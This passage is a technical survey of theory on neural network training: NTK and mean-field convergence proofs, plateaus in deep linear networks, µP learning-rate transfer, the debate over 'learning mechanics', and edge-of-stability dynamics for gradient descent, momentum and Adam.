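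*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) extended the argument to deep ReLU networks, including convolutional and residual networks, and to stochastic gradient descent. The width Allen-Zhu and colleagues require is polynomial in the number of examples, the depth and the inverse of the smallest distance between two inputs. They keep it from growing exponentially with depth by showing that random ReLU layers roughly preserve the size of signals and gradients. A cruder analysis would let signals grow or shrink by a constant factor at each layer, and would therefore need a width exponential in depth. They call their polynomials "quite large" and concede that these might not apply directly to practical networks.

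Later proofs lowered the required width considerably. *Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures* (Jakhmola, 2025) lists published width requirements for deep networks ranging from n¹⁴ down to n, under differing assumptions. Even a width of n would mean 50,000 units for CIFAR-10, about a hundred times the width Mu and Klabjan used in the experiments described above.

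### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

A nearly constant kernel is a stronger condition than the proof needs. For the squared-error loss above, ‖∇F‖² = uᵀKu, which is at least 2λF. This is a case of the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition:

‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ μF(w) for some μ > 0

The previous section's inequality for the loss (ab − 1)² has the same form. The condition and the descent lemma together imply exponential convergence, because each step with learning rate 1/L multiplies the loss by at most 1 − μ/(2L).

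Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, propose this as the general framework. They show that the condition need only hold in a ball around the starting point, with a radius proportional to 1/μ. The ball then contains a point of zero loss, and gradient descent converges to one exponentially fast. K can change by any amount, provided that its smallest eigenvalue stays bounded away from zero. Making the network very wide is one way to ensure this. Liu et al. also extend the result to wide networks with a nonlinear output layer, whose kernels do not stay nearly constant.

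Convexity would not work as the framework, even close to a solution. For example, the loss (ab − 1)² is zero at (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), but about 0.32 halfway between them. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. Because the curve ab = 1 bends everywhere, the loss is also positive halfway between any two nearby points on it.

### A claim for almost every architecture

Jakhmola claims a much more general theorem that requires no minimum width. It covers any network built from polynomial layers and a nonlinear function made of polynomial pieces, such as leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant. Jakhmola claims that gradient flow on the squared error converges exponentially with probability 1 if the number of parameters is at least the number of examples times the number of outputs per example, and the inputs and starting parameters come from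 continuous probability distributions.

Jakhmola first observes that K has a zero eigenvalue only where certain determinants vanish. These determinants are piecewise polynomials in the parameters and inputs, so Jakhmola concludes that they vanish only on a set of zero volume. Much as in the proof about strict saddles, gradient flow is reversible and maps sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume. The parameters therefore have zero probability of being in that set at any later time. The rate λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of K between time 0 and time T.

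The first of these steps fails for some networks that the theorem covers, because the determinants can be zero everywhere. One such network has a single hidden unit, h(x) = b·σ(ax), where σ is leaky ReLU, and is trained on the first section's two examples, input 1 with label 3 and input 2 with label 4. It has P = 2 and nM = 2. Both inputs are positive, so the network always multiplies them by the same number, and the average squared error can't fall below the 0.4 found in the first section.

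Even where the determinants behave well, a property that holds with probability one at each time need not hold with probability one at all times simultaneously. A point that starts at a random position between −1 and 0 and moves right at constant speed has zero probability of being at 0 at any particular moment, but is certain to pass through 0. When P equals nM, the set where K has a zero eigenvalue typically has only one dimension fewer than the parameter space, so a path can cross it in the same way.

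The rate also depends on T, because the smallest eigenvalue can shrink as T grows even if it is positive for each T. If it fell as 1/(1 + t)², for example, the bound on the squared error would level off at e⁻², or about 14%, of the initial value, and so would not guarantee zero loss.

For plain ReLU, Jakhmola compares two kernels entry by entry and infers that one has the larger quadratic form. This doesn't follow, since a 2 × 2 matrix of ones is at least as large as the identity matrix in every entry, but its smallest eigenvalue is 0 and the identity's is 1. The conclusion is also false for ReLU, because a finite network has some chance of starting with every hidden unit inactive on every example, and gradient flow then leaves those units' weights unchanged.

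The result may well hold for many ordinary overparameterized networks, but this proof doesn't establish that. In Jakhmola's experiments on random data, the loss curves came closer to exponential decay as the number of parameters grew. Those runs used a learning rate of 0.00001 to approximate gradient flow, which runs in continuous time. Gradient flow can't overshoot a minimum the way gradient descent with larger steps can, so developers can't get a usable learning rate from a theorem about it without further work.

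### The count for a language model

The requirement that P, the number of parameters, be at least nM is not specific to Jakhmola. Fitting n examples exactly, with M outputs each, means solving nM equations, and K has nM rows. The rank of K can't exceed P. As Liu and colleagues point out, if P is less than nM, the smallest eigenvalue of K is zero at every parameter setting, so the argument doesn't apply.

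For a language model trained on 10¹² tokens with a vocabulary of 10⁵ entries, nM is 10¹⁷. A model with a trillion parameters would be too small by a factor of 100,000. At two bytes per parameter, a model that met the requirement would take up 200 petabytes.

Fitting the training data exactly is the wrong goal for language models, because the same context can have several continuations, which keeps the lowest attainable loss above zero. For models that are almost large enough to fit the data exactly, Liu and colleagues suggest a weaker condition, in which the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality holds only while the loss is above some threshold. Gradient descent then reduces the loss to roughly that threshold. They leave open whether large language models satisfy this condition.

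Smaller datasets make it easier for a network to have more parameters than constraints. A reward model that gives a single score and learns from a million human judgements must satisfy about a million constraints, far fewer than the number of parameters in a model with billions. Having more parameters than constraints is necessary but not sufficient, and the published proofs also require particular widths, starting points and learning rates.

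### Tests of the fixed kernel

Jacot and colleagues measured how much the kernel changes when small four-layer networks are trained on points on a circle. After 200 steps, the kernel had grown noticeably at width 500 but had barely changed at width 10,000. In their MNIST experiment, the narrower networks unexpectedly seemed to converge faster than the wide ones. Jacot and colleagues suggest that kernel growth may be the reason, because multiplying the kernel by a constant has the same effect as raising the learning rate.

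If K never changed, training would amount to fitting a linear model on fixed features, and a formula would give the final predictions without any training. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019), Arora and colleagues computed such predictions for infinitely wide convolutional networks. Their best kernel was about 77% accurate on CIFAR-10, which was strong for a kernel method but about 6 percentage points below the corresponding finite network, trained without extras such as batch normalization. The gap suggests that the finite network gained something from training that the fixed kernel lacks.

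Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite a follow-up proof that three-layer residual networks can efficiently learn some functions that no kernel method can. Mu and Klabjan call training that stays near the starting point "lazy training" and cite several later studies in which it led to worse models. The convergence proofs are therefore most secure for networks so wide that they behave like kernel methods, and practical networks get part of their accuracy from departing from that behavior.

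### Fitting any labels at all

The kernel K is computed from the inputs and the network's gradients, not the labels. In the theorem of Du and colleagues, the labels need only be bounded, so the same guarantee holds for labels chosen by coin flips. A later section describes an experiment in which real networks also fit random labels. Zero training loss is therefore no evidence that a network has learned anything beyond its training set.

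The labels do affect the speed of training. In the two-input example, an error shared by both inputs shrinks a hundred times faster than errors of opposite sign, so the network fits similar labels on similar inputs much faster than conflicting ones. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) uses the labels differently, by measuring the margin by which the limiting kernel of a two-layer ReLU classifier can separate the classes. This margin can differ between true and random labels. The required width then grows only with powers of the logarithm of n, and the theorem also bounds the error on new examples.

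Even that theorem takes the labels as given. If human graders had labeled the claw in front of the ball as a successful grasp, a wide enough reward model would fit those labels as exactly as it would fit correct ones.

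## Networks that learn features

When the kernel stays fixed, training only changes how a network combines features it had from the start, and the loss always falls fastest at the beginning. In practical networks, training also changes the features themselves, meaning how the hidden layers respond to a given input. Most proofs about such training cover simpler networks, with either no nonlinear functions or only one hidden layer. These proofs explain behaviour that a fixed kernel rules out, such as a loss that stays flat for a long time and then suddenly drops.

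### Plateaus in a deep linear network

A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinear functions, so it multiplies its input by a chain of matrices. A single matrix could represent the same function, but the loss isn't convex in the parameters and training is quite unlike ordinary linear regression. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out the whole course of training for a network with two weight matrices.

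If the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlations between inputs and outputs split into separate modes. Each mode pairs one input pattern with one output pattern and has a strength c. If the starting weights line up with these patterns, the modes don't interact, and each behaves like the two-parameter network of the earlier sections, with loss ½(c − ab)².

Under gradient flow, a changes at the rate b(c − ab) and b at the rate a(c − ab). If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and their product s = ab obeys

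ds/dt = (a² + b²)(c − s) = 2s(c − s)

The solution is an S-shaped curve:

s(t) = c / (1 + (c/s₀ − 1)e^(−2ct))

A mode of strength c that starts from a value s₀ reaches c/2 at time ln(c/s₀ − 1)/(2c). When s₀ is 0.0001, a mode of strength 2 reaches half its strength at time 2.5, approximately, and a mode of strength 0.5 does so at about 8.5.

Suppose a network has only these two modes. Its loss starts at 2.125 and falls by only half a percent by time 1. It then drops steeply to 0.124 by time 3.5 as the network learns the strong mode. The loss barely changes over the next two units of time, reaching 0.114, and then falls below 0.001 by time 11 as the network learns the weak mode. If someone stopped training at time 5 because the loss had flattened, the network would have learned almost nothing of the weak mode.

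The plateaus come from the factor s in the equation. The tangent kernel of a mode is a² + b² = 2s, which for the strong mode grows 20,000-fold during training. An initial size a hundred times smaller would delay the two modes by 1.2 and 4.6 units of time, but wouldn't change how long each takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its target. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes the same pattern for whole matrices. Training stays near a saddle point for a time proportional to the logarithm of one over the initial size, then moves to the next saddle in a time that doesn't depend on the initial size.

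Saxe and colleagues' formula matched simulations that started from small random weights reasonably well. It also roughly matched a tanh network on the same artificial task, although they warn that this agreement probably depends on the problem. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) shows that sequential learning can fail even in a linear network whose modes don't interact, and leaves open whether it always occurs when all the modes interact. Minibatch noise seems less of a problem. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), a six-layer linear network still learned in stages despite the noise, but each mode took longer to learn.

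The order of learning also depends on the optimizer. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses spectral gradient descent, an idealized form of the Muon optimizer that gives every direction of a weight matrix's gradient the same size. All modes then grow at the same rate until each reaches its target, so larger gradients no longer make strong modes appear much earlier. Simon and colleagues list Muon among the methods that consistently beat plain stochastic gradient descent on large language models. The strong-modes-first result may therefore poorly describe models trained with Muon.

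### The mean-field limit

The kernel proofs divide the sum over a layer's m units by √m. Dividing by m instead leads to a different limit. If every unit moves by δ, each changes the output by about δ/m, and together they change it by about δ. Changing the output by 1 therefore requires each unit to move by about 1, however wide the network is. Each unit's gradient also has a factor of 1/m, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to m.

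In a very wide network of this kind, each unit has a negligible effect, and a probability distribution over the units' parameters describes the function. This is the mean-field limit, named after a method in physics for systems of many particles. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that when stochastic gradient descent trains a network with one hidden layer, this distribution approximately follows a differential equation. Each step uses a fresh example, so the result concerns the population loss.

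Describing the network as a distribution over units makes the loss convex. The output is an average over units, so mixing two distributions half and half averages their outputs, and the squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors. But convexity doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds the minimum, because gradient descent can only move units continuously. The loss might be lower with some units in an empty region that no existing unit can reach by going downhill.

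*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) gives conditions that exclude such failures. In the version closest to ReLU networks, the starting distribution must contain units pointing in every direction, and doubling all of a unit's parameters must multiply its output by a fixed factor. Gradient flow moves the units continuously, so they continue to cover every direction. If more weight in some direction would lower the loss, units already point that way, and gradient flow makes them grow until they affect the output. A distribution that could still be improved is therefore unstable, so if the flow converges, it converges to a global minimum.

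The theorem assumes that the gradient flow converges, because Chizat and Bach couldn't rule out flows that never do. It also assumes units in every direction, which no finite network has, and it gives neither a width nor a training time. Standard ReLU networks don't quite qualify, because the kink in the ReLU prevents Chizat and Bach from defining the gradient flow, so they use a smoother parameterization of the same functions.

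Their experiments suggest that modest widths can be enough. On a two-dimensional task whose labels came from a network with four ReLU units, training failed with 5 units and succeeded with 10 and with 100. On several artificial problems, training needed only slightly more units than the simplest solution uses. If the units are instead fixed on a grid and only their output weights are trained, the problem is convex, but the number of units needed grows exponentially with the dimension. These were small problems with known solutions, but the comparison is good evidence that moving the units during training helps.

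Mei and colleagues bound a finite network's distance from the limit by an expression that shrinks as 1/√m, where m is the number of units, but grows as e^(Ct) with training time t, for some constant C. With a million units, e^(Ct) cancels the 1/√m factor by about t = 7/C. They also prove a general convergence theorem for training with added noise and a penalty on large weights. The training time needed doesn't depend on the width, but judging from their proof, it can grow exponentially with the number of parameters per unit. Since the required width grows exponentially with the training time, the width could be doubly exponential in that number.

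Mei and colleagues also built an example where training can fail. The network had to separate two classes of points that share a centre and differ only in spread, using units whose response first falls and then rises. The loss became small with one scale of starting weights but stayed high with another, and the differential equation predicted both outcomes. The failure doesn't contradict Chizat and Bach's result, because these units had no trainable output weights and so lacked the scaling property that the proof needs.

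Later work has reduced the dependence on time but requires other assumptions. According to *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (2025), added noise removes the exponential factor if the distributions satisfy a logarithmic Sobolev inequality. Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, do not need the noise. They show that if the loss in the infinite-width limit falls faster than 1/t², then a polynomial number of units, examples and steps is enough to reach any given loss. The difficulty is then proving that the limit converges that fast. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) describes convergence under milder, more realistic assumptions as still largely open.

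### Learning rates that carry over to larger models

The clearest practical use of the mean-field idea has been in choosing learning rates. If a unit in a hidden layer receives m inputs of size about 1, and its weights start as random numbers of size 1/√m, the weighted inputs largely cancel and their sum is about 1. The changes that training makes to the weights don't cancel in the same way, because the gradient lines them up with the inputs. An optimizer such as Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate α, so one step can change the sum by about αm. For α = 0.001, that change is about 1 at width 1,000 but about 10 at width 10,000, so a learning rate that suits the narrow network is likely to be far too high for the wide one.

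Dividing this layer's learning rate by the width fixes the problem. In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out such rules for every layer of a deep network. Their maximal update parameterization, or µP, scales starting weights and learning rates by powers of the width so that features in every layer keep changing noticeably without blowing up. Simon and colleagues explain that the analysis covers all such power-law scalings. As the width grows, those that neither blow up nor do nothing approach one of only two kinds of limit, in which features either stay frozen, as in kernel training, or evolve.

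If the scaling works, developers can tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Yang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). Simon and colleagues reproduce its results for transformers of various widths trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Under the usual parameterization, the best learning rate fell as width increased, while under µP it stayed almost the same.

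The theory explains why a stable best learning rate exists at infinite width, but not why it settles at the widths developers use. Simon and colleagues cite later work suggesting that a few statistics of the weight matrices settle quickly as width grows and largely determine the best rate. They call the broader belief that finite networks approximate infinite ones the "Discretization Hypothesis", and acknowledge that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. Even when transfer across widths works perfectly, it gives a good setting for training but doesn't guarantee what loss training will reach.

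### Structure that gradients barely reveal

Some patterns are hard for gradient descent to find even when the network could easily represent them. In another of Mei and colleagues' experiments, inputs had 320 dimensions and the two classes differed only in their spread along 60 of them. A network of 800 ReLU units eventually reached a very small loss, but only after long periods in which the loss barely changed.

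A single-index model shows where such delays come from. The label is g(u·x), where x is a list of d random numbers from a normal distribution, u is an unknown direction and g is a function of one variable. If a unit's weights point in a random direction, their overlap s with u (the cosine of the angle between them) is about 1/√d, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. The unit learns u as training raises s towards 1.

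How fast s grows at first depends on g. If the label is correlated with u·x, the gradient has a component towards u even when s is zero. For g(z) = z² − 1, there is no such correlation because positive and negative values of z cancel, and the component towards u is proportional to s. For g(z) = z³ − 3z, it is proportional to s². In general, it is proportional to s^(k−1), where k is the lowest degree of Hermite polynomial with which g is correlated. Leaving out constants, the time for s to grow from 0.01 to 0.5 is about 0.5 for k = 1, 4 for k = 2, 98 for k = 3 and 5,000 for k = 4.

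When k = 2, early growth is the same as in the deep linear network, where the rate is also proportional to s. Limited data make learning even harder for larger k. Averaging the gradient over n examples leaves a random error of about 1/√n, so detecting a pull of size s^(k−1) at the start takes roughly d^(k−1) examples. For d = 10,000 and k = 3, that is 100 million examples.

Feature learning still has an advantage over a fixed kernel here. Once a unit has learned the direction u, the remaining problem has one dimension instead of 10,000. Simon and colleagues cite several proofs that networks learn such targets from fewer examples than kernel methods need, because training finds the relevant directions.

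Parities are an extreme case, in which each input is a list of d values, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. Knowing any k − 1 of the relevant values gives no information about the label, so finding only some of them does not reduce the error. With squared error, the label affects the gradient for each parameter only through its correlation with the derivative of the network's output with respect to that parameter. Different parities are uncorrelated, so any bounded function's squared correlations with them sum to at most a constant.

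For d = 100 and k = 10 there are about 17 trillion possible parities. With that constant equal to 1, a typical correlation is at most about 0.0000002, and distinguishing it from sampling error would take trillions of examples. But solving a system of linear equations can normally identify the right parity from a little over 100 examples, so the difficulty comes from learning from averaged gradients. Targets with simpler parts can be much easier to learn. If the label is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, for example, the network can learn the first term directly, and having x₁ in its features makes the second easier to find.

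### Learning mechanics

Most of these results concern networks far simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues (April 2026) nevertheless argue that the results belong to the emerging science of learning mechanics. Its goal would be to predict aggregate quantities such as the loss accurately in typical cases, rather than bound them in the worst case, and to test those predictions by experiment, as physicists do.

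Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence. Some settings, such as deep linear networks, have exact solutions. Large systems become simpler in limits such as infinite width. Some measurements follow simple empirical laws. µP is evidence that theory can account for the settings of a training run. Finally, different systems often arrive at similar results; for instance, two kinds of image generator produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Simon and colleagues add that some of the apparent similarity between networks' internal representations depends on how researchers measure it.

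The best-known empirical laws are scaling laws, in which a model's test loss falls roughly as a power of its size, of the amount of training data and of the computation used to train it. Ten times the computation lowers the loss by 11% if the exponent is 0.05, and by 21% if it is 0.1. Developers can estimate an exponent from small models and extrapolate to larger ones. However, Simon and colleagues concede that no framework can robustly predict exponents in advance across realistic settings, and that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law at all.

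They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the study of the features and algorithms inside trained networks) to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They describe learning mechanics as "the farthest from model psychology".

### The dispute over its relevance

The reviewer in *Quick Paper Review*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, thinks Simon and colleagues argue better that some theory exists than that it is broad or useful, but isn't convinced of either claim. The reviewer says learning mechanics has mostly explained known phenomena after the fact. The main exception is µP, though the reviewer points out that trial and error or a simple toy model could have given the same rules. Deep learning engineers had told the reviewer that academic theories of this kind were not useful in practice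 for large language models.

Simon and colleagues anticipate much of this. They expect a theory of large language models to take a long time, and argue that "local theories" of parts of the training process are useful in the meantime. Their examples include scaling laws, µP, methods for tracing a model's outputs to its training data, and new optimizers. When Imbue, where Simon works, announced the paper, it claimed that production-scale language-model training now uses µP, but named no model that does. The two accounts of current practice conflict, and neither is detailed enough to settle the question. The toy-model objection seems weaker. The short calculation above does recover one of the µP rules, but a simple derivation doesn't make a theory less useful.

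The reviewer's other objection, which matters more for anyone seeking guarantees, is that learning mechanics doesn't try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to audit that network rigorously. Simon and colleagues reply to a similar objection that science needs all three levels, with interpretability connecting the other two. They hope learning mechanics will make interpretability's assumptions precise, such as the assumption that features correspond to directions in a network's internal activity. This is a reasonable research plan, but it doesn't yet provide an argument from a training process to a model's goals.

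A commenter on the review argued instead that the missing complexity probably lies in the data, because the theory of learning has become so sophisticated and still explains so little about frontier models. The reviewer replied that the theory of 2016 was sophisticated too, and that its failures had already shown that any explanation must refer to what the network is learning. The reviewer added that generalization depends on the learner as well as the data, since a rock learns nothing from any dataset. Simon and colleagues also want a theory that covers both the learner and the data.

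The solvable models favour this last position. In the deep linear network, the strengths of the modes depend only on the data, but whether the network learns the strong ones first depends on the optimizer. A program that solves linear equations can easily learn a parity that gradient descent can hardly detect. A theory that considered only the data could not explain either difference.

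## Learning rates too large for the standard proof

The convergence proofs so far either assume a small learning rate or treat training as a continuous flow. In practice, gradient descent often reaches a state where the descent lemma no longer guarantees that the next step will lower the loss, yet the loss still falls over longer periods. Researchers can now predict this behaviour accurately in small networks, but have proved only in special cases that it must happen.

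### The stability threshold

Suppose the loss along one direction is ½λx², where x is the signed distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The slope is λx, so a step with learning rate α multiplies x by 1 − αλ. With α = 0.01 and λ = 150, this factor is −0.5, so each step jumps over the minimum and lands half as far away on the other side. After ten steps the distance is about a thousandth of its initial size. With λ = 210 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the distance has grown 117-fold. The distance shrinks only if λ is below 2/α, which is 200 here.

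A quadratic loss with many parameters splits into independent directions of this kind. The direction with the largest curvature, which is called the sharpness, becomes unstable first, so gradient descent is stable only if the sharpness is below 2/α. The descent lemma's guaranteed decrease in the loss also shrinks to zero at this threshold, and the quadratic shows that no better analysis could extend the guarantee beyond it.

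### Sharpness rises to the threshold

A network's sharpness changes as its parameters move. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) measured it during full-batch training, which uses the exact gradient. According to *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026), the sharpness rose steadily until it reached 2/α and then oscillated around that value. The training loss spiked sharply at times but kept falling on average.

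This undermines the usual advice to pick a learning rate to suit the smoothness constant L, because the sharpness that training reaches depends on the learning rate. Halving α doubles the threshold, but the sharpness may keep rising until it reaches the new one. Training doesn't always stay at the edge, however. In an experiment in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026), a network trained with cross-entropy, the log-probability loss used for classification, left the edge after about 1,000 steps.

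### How the oscillations limit themselves

On a quadratic, a sharpness above 2/α makes training diverge. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why networks behave differently: large oscillations push the parameters towards regions of lower sharpness. A two-parameter loss that Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, mentions is enough to show how:

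F(x, y) = ½yx² − εy

Here x is the position across a valley, y is the position along it, and ε is a small positive number. The curvature across the valley is y, so the valley narrows as y increases. One step of gradient descent replaces x with (1 − αy)x and y with y + α(ε − ½x²). With α = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is 6.67 and training goes through a cycle:

1. While y is below 6.67, x shrinks towards zero and y rises by about 0.003 per step.
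2. Once y passes 6.67, x changes sign at every step and grows. At y = 6.8 it grows by 4% per step.
3. When x is more than about 0.14 from zero, ½x² exceeds ε and y starts to fall.
4. When y is back below 6.67, x shrinks again, and eventually y resumes its rise.

The sign of x alternates, so its direct effects cancel over two steps, but x² is always positive, so its effect on y accumulates. Similarly, if a network's parameters oscillate by a distance x on either side of a centre along the sharpest direction, the gradients at the two ends average to approximately the gradient at the centre plus ½x²∇S, where S is the sharpness. Under gradient descent, the extra term pushes S down.

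The mechanism needs some disturbance to start the oscillation. In one of Berthier's simulations, x became so small during the climb that y went far past the threshold before the oscillation grew large enough to matter. The correction was so strong that training diverged. Adding a slight constant slope across the valley prevented this, and Berthier conjectures that some such disturbance is necessary. Rounding errors can supply the disturbance in real training. Regis and Chewi found that rounding in single-precision arithmetic kept the oscillation at around 10⁻⁸ before the threshold, and that networks trained in the more exact double precision stabilized later.

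### The central flow

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, proposed an equation for the smoothed path w̄ that the oscillating parameters follow. With one sharp direction it is

dw̄/dt = −α[∇F(w̄) + ½σ²∇S(w̄)]

One unit of t is one training step, and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. Below the threshold, σ² is zero and the equation is ordinary gradient flow. At the threshold, σ² takes whatever value stops S from rising further. If ordinary gradient flow would raise S, that value is

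σ² = −2(∇S·∇F)/‖∇S‖²

For the two-parameter loss this gives σ² = 2ε, the value of x² at which y stops changing. The central flow is therefore gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/α. If following the gradient would take the flow out of this region, it moves along the boundary instead. When several eigenvalues reach 2/α together, a matrix replaces σ², and finding it requires solving a small optimization problem at every moment.

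The central flow also predicts what a developer would measure during training. For example, the average training loss is about σ²/α higher than the loss at the centre of the valley, because the parameters sit on its sides. Berthier reports that Cohen and colleagues found the flow an excellent approximation to the averaged path across many datasets and architectures. When Marion ran the flow on a convolutional network trained on 1,000 images, it predicted both the training loss and the moving average of the squared gradient norm well.

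### What replaces steady descent

At the edge of stability, a step can raise the loss and the gradient need not become small, so both of the descent lemma's conclusions can fail. In the two-parameter example, if y starts exactly at the threshold and x at √(2ε), about 0.14, then x alternates between 0.14 and −0.14 while y stays still. The slope across the valley keeps a magnitude of about 0.94 however long training continues.

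The central flow restores part of the guarantee for the centre of the oscillation. Along the flow, F(w̄) changes at the rate −‖dw̄/dt‖²/α, so it never rises. But the flow can stop at the boundary even if the loss would be lower beyond it, so the point where it stops need not be a stationary point of the loss. In the two-parameter example, y stops at 6.67 although the loss at the centre would keep falling if y increased.

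Even this weaker guarantee applies to the flow rather than to gradient descent. Transferring it would require a proof that the two stay close, which the 2026 papers don't give for general networks.

### Three timescales

Cohen and colleagues derived the central flow heuristically, without specifying the averaging period. Berthier identifies a limit in which the flow should become exact. The loss has the form g + εh, where g has a valley of minima and εh adds a weak slope along it. The limit takes ε to zero while keeping the learning rate α fixed. The more familiar limit, in which the learning rate goes to zero, can't describe the edge of stability because the threshold 2/α becomes infinite.

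In the two-parameter example, x changes sign at every step. Near the steady oscillation, a full cycle of growth and correction takes about 150 steps if ε = 0.01, and y needs about 330 steps to rise by 1 on its way to the threshold. If ε = 0.0001, the cycle takes about 1,500 steps and the rise about 33,000. So as ε shrinks, the cycles become fast compared with the movement along the valley. If their size also shrinks in proportion to √ε, only the central flow remains in the limit. In this example, successive cycles slowly grow and can become too large to meet this condition. Berthier's main example adds an x³ term to the loss, and a large enough term damps the cycles. Networks also seem to damp them when only one eigenvalue is at the threshold.

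Berthier treats the three timescales as independent variables, expands the gradient descent equation in powers of √ε, and rules out terms that would grow without limit. This method is standard in physics and applied mathematics, but it doesn't bound the error. Berthier describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence. The derivation also assumes that the limiting path stays below the threshold, an assumption that failed in the simulation above.

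Marion lists several narrower problems that have complete proofs, including simple two-layer networks and logistic regression on data that a linear classifier can separate. For logistic regression, large learning rates are known to speed up convergence.

### Edge Flow and rod flow

Two newer models also follow the individual cycles that the central flow averages out. Edge Flow, Marion's model, has separate equations for the centre, direction and size of the oscillation. The oscillation grows exponentially when the sharpness is above 2/α and decays when the sharpness is below it. The sharpness therefore overshoots this threshold and falls back, as in real training, whereas the central flow holds it exactly at 2/α.

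Marion tested Edge Flow on four types of network trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10, and it tracked gradient descent closely. Edge Flow also suggested a way to avoid loss spikes, which is to start with a larger oscillation. In a small network trained on 400 images, this made self-stabilization start sooner and reduced the spike. Marion suggests adding a little noise along the sharpest direction in large-scale training, but has not tested this. The derivation of Edge Flow is deliberately informal, and Marion leaves a rigorous error analysis to later work.

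Rod flow treats two consecutive parameter settings as the ends of a rod and tracks the rod's midpoint and extent. An earlier version could not follow training through the onset of the edge of stability, because its measure of the rod's length mixed the oscillation with the slow drift of the midpoint. Regis and Chewi correct this and argue that averaging rod flow over the self-stabilization cycles gives the central flow.

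Regis and Chewi tested both flows on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer, with about 31,000 to 157,000 parameters. All three were trained on the same 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. Both flows stayed more than ten times closer to gradient descent's actual path than ordinary gradient flow did. The error rose about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the threshold and about twofold when a third did, but the flows kept their tenfold advantage. This is good evidence for the mechanism in small networks, though Regis and Chewi acknowledge that they have not proved that either flow tracks gradient descent.

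### Thresholds for momentum and Adam

Most practical optimizers use momentum, which replaces the gradient with a running average. If β is the weight on the old average, a gradient that keeps the same sign is almost unchanged, but one that flips sign at every step shrinks by a factor of (1 − β)/(1 + β). For the usual β = 0.9, this is 1/19. The curvature must be 19 times larger to sustain an oscillation, so the threshold rises from 2/α to 38/α.

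Adam also divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. The threshold is again 38/α, but it now applies to the sharpness after this rescaling. Oscillations can keep the rescaled sharpness below the threshold by pushing the parameters towards flatter regions, as before, and by increasing the squared gradients, which shortens Adam's steps. Regis and Chewi's flows for Adam stayed 20 to 30 times closer to the real path than the ordinary continuous-time model on the fully connected network and the transformer, and about six times closer on the convolutional network, where the rescaled sharpness levelled off just below the threshold.

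AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step, has almost the same threshold. In the fully connected network, the shrinkage lowered the threshold by only 0.005%, but training reached it at step 7,200 instead of step 4,900. Regis and Chewi had chosen a shrinkage strong enough to cause a noticeable delay.

### Minibatch noise

All of these flows describe full-batch training, while developers train large models on minibatches. Minibatch noise can lower the learning-rate threshold, as the one-parameter example from the first section shows. Its two training examples have curvatures 2 and 8, and its full-batch threshold is 0.4. At a learning rate of 0.35, full-batch steps multiply the error by −0.75 and converge. A step on one random example multiplies the error by either 0.3 or −1.8, apart from a constant shift. The average of the squared factors is about 1.67,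 so the expected squared error grows without limit. It stays bounded only if the learning rate is below about 0.29.

*Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) reports a similar effect in networks. With minibatches, the full-batch sharpness settles below 2/α, while a curvature measure computed on the minibatches hovers near 2/α. Regis and Chewi leave extending their flows to minibatches for future work.

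### When Adam moves the wrong way

Adam has another problem that a small learning rate doesn't solve. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2018), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, constructed simple problems where it converges to the worst possible answer. In one of them, a parameter must stay between −1 and 1, and its gradient is a large positive number, such as 3, on every third step and −1 on the others. The average gradient is then positive, so the best value is −1, but Adam converges to 1.

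Suppose Adam uses no momentum and gives a weight of 0.1 to the old average of squared gradients. When the gradient is 3, the average jumps, and dividing by its square root reduces the step to about 1.05α downwards. The average then falls quickly, so the other two steps are about 0.76α and 0.97α upwards. The parameter rises by 0.68α every three steps until it reaches 1.

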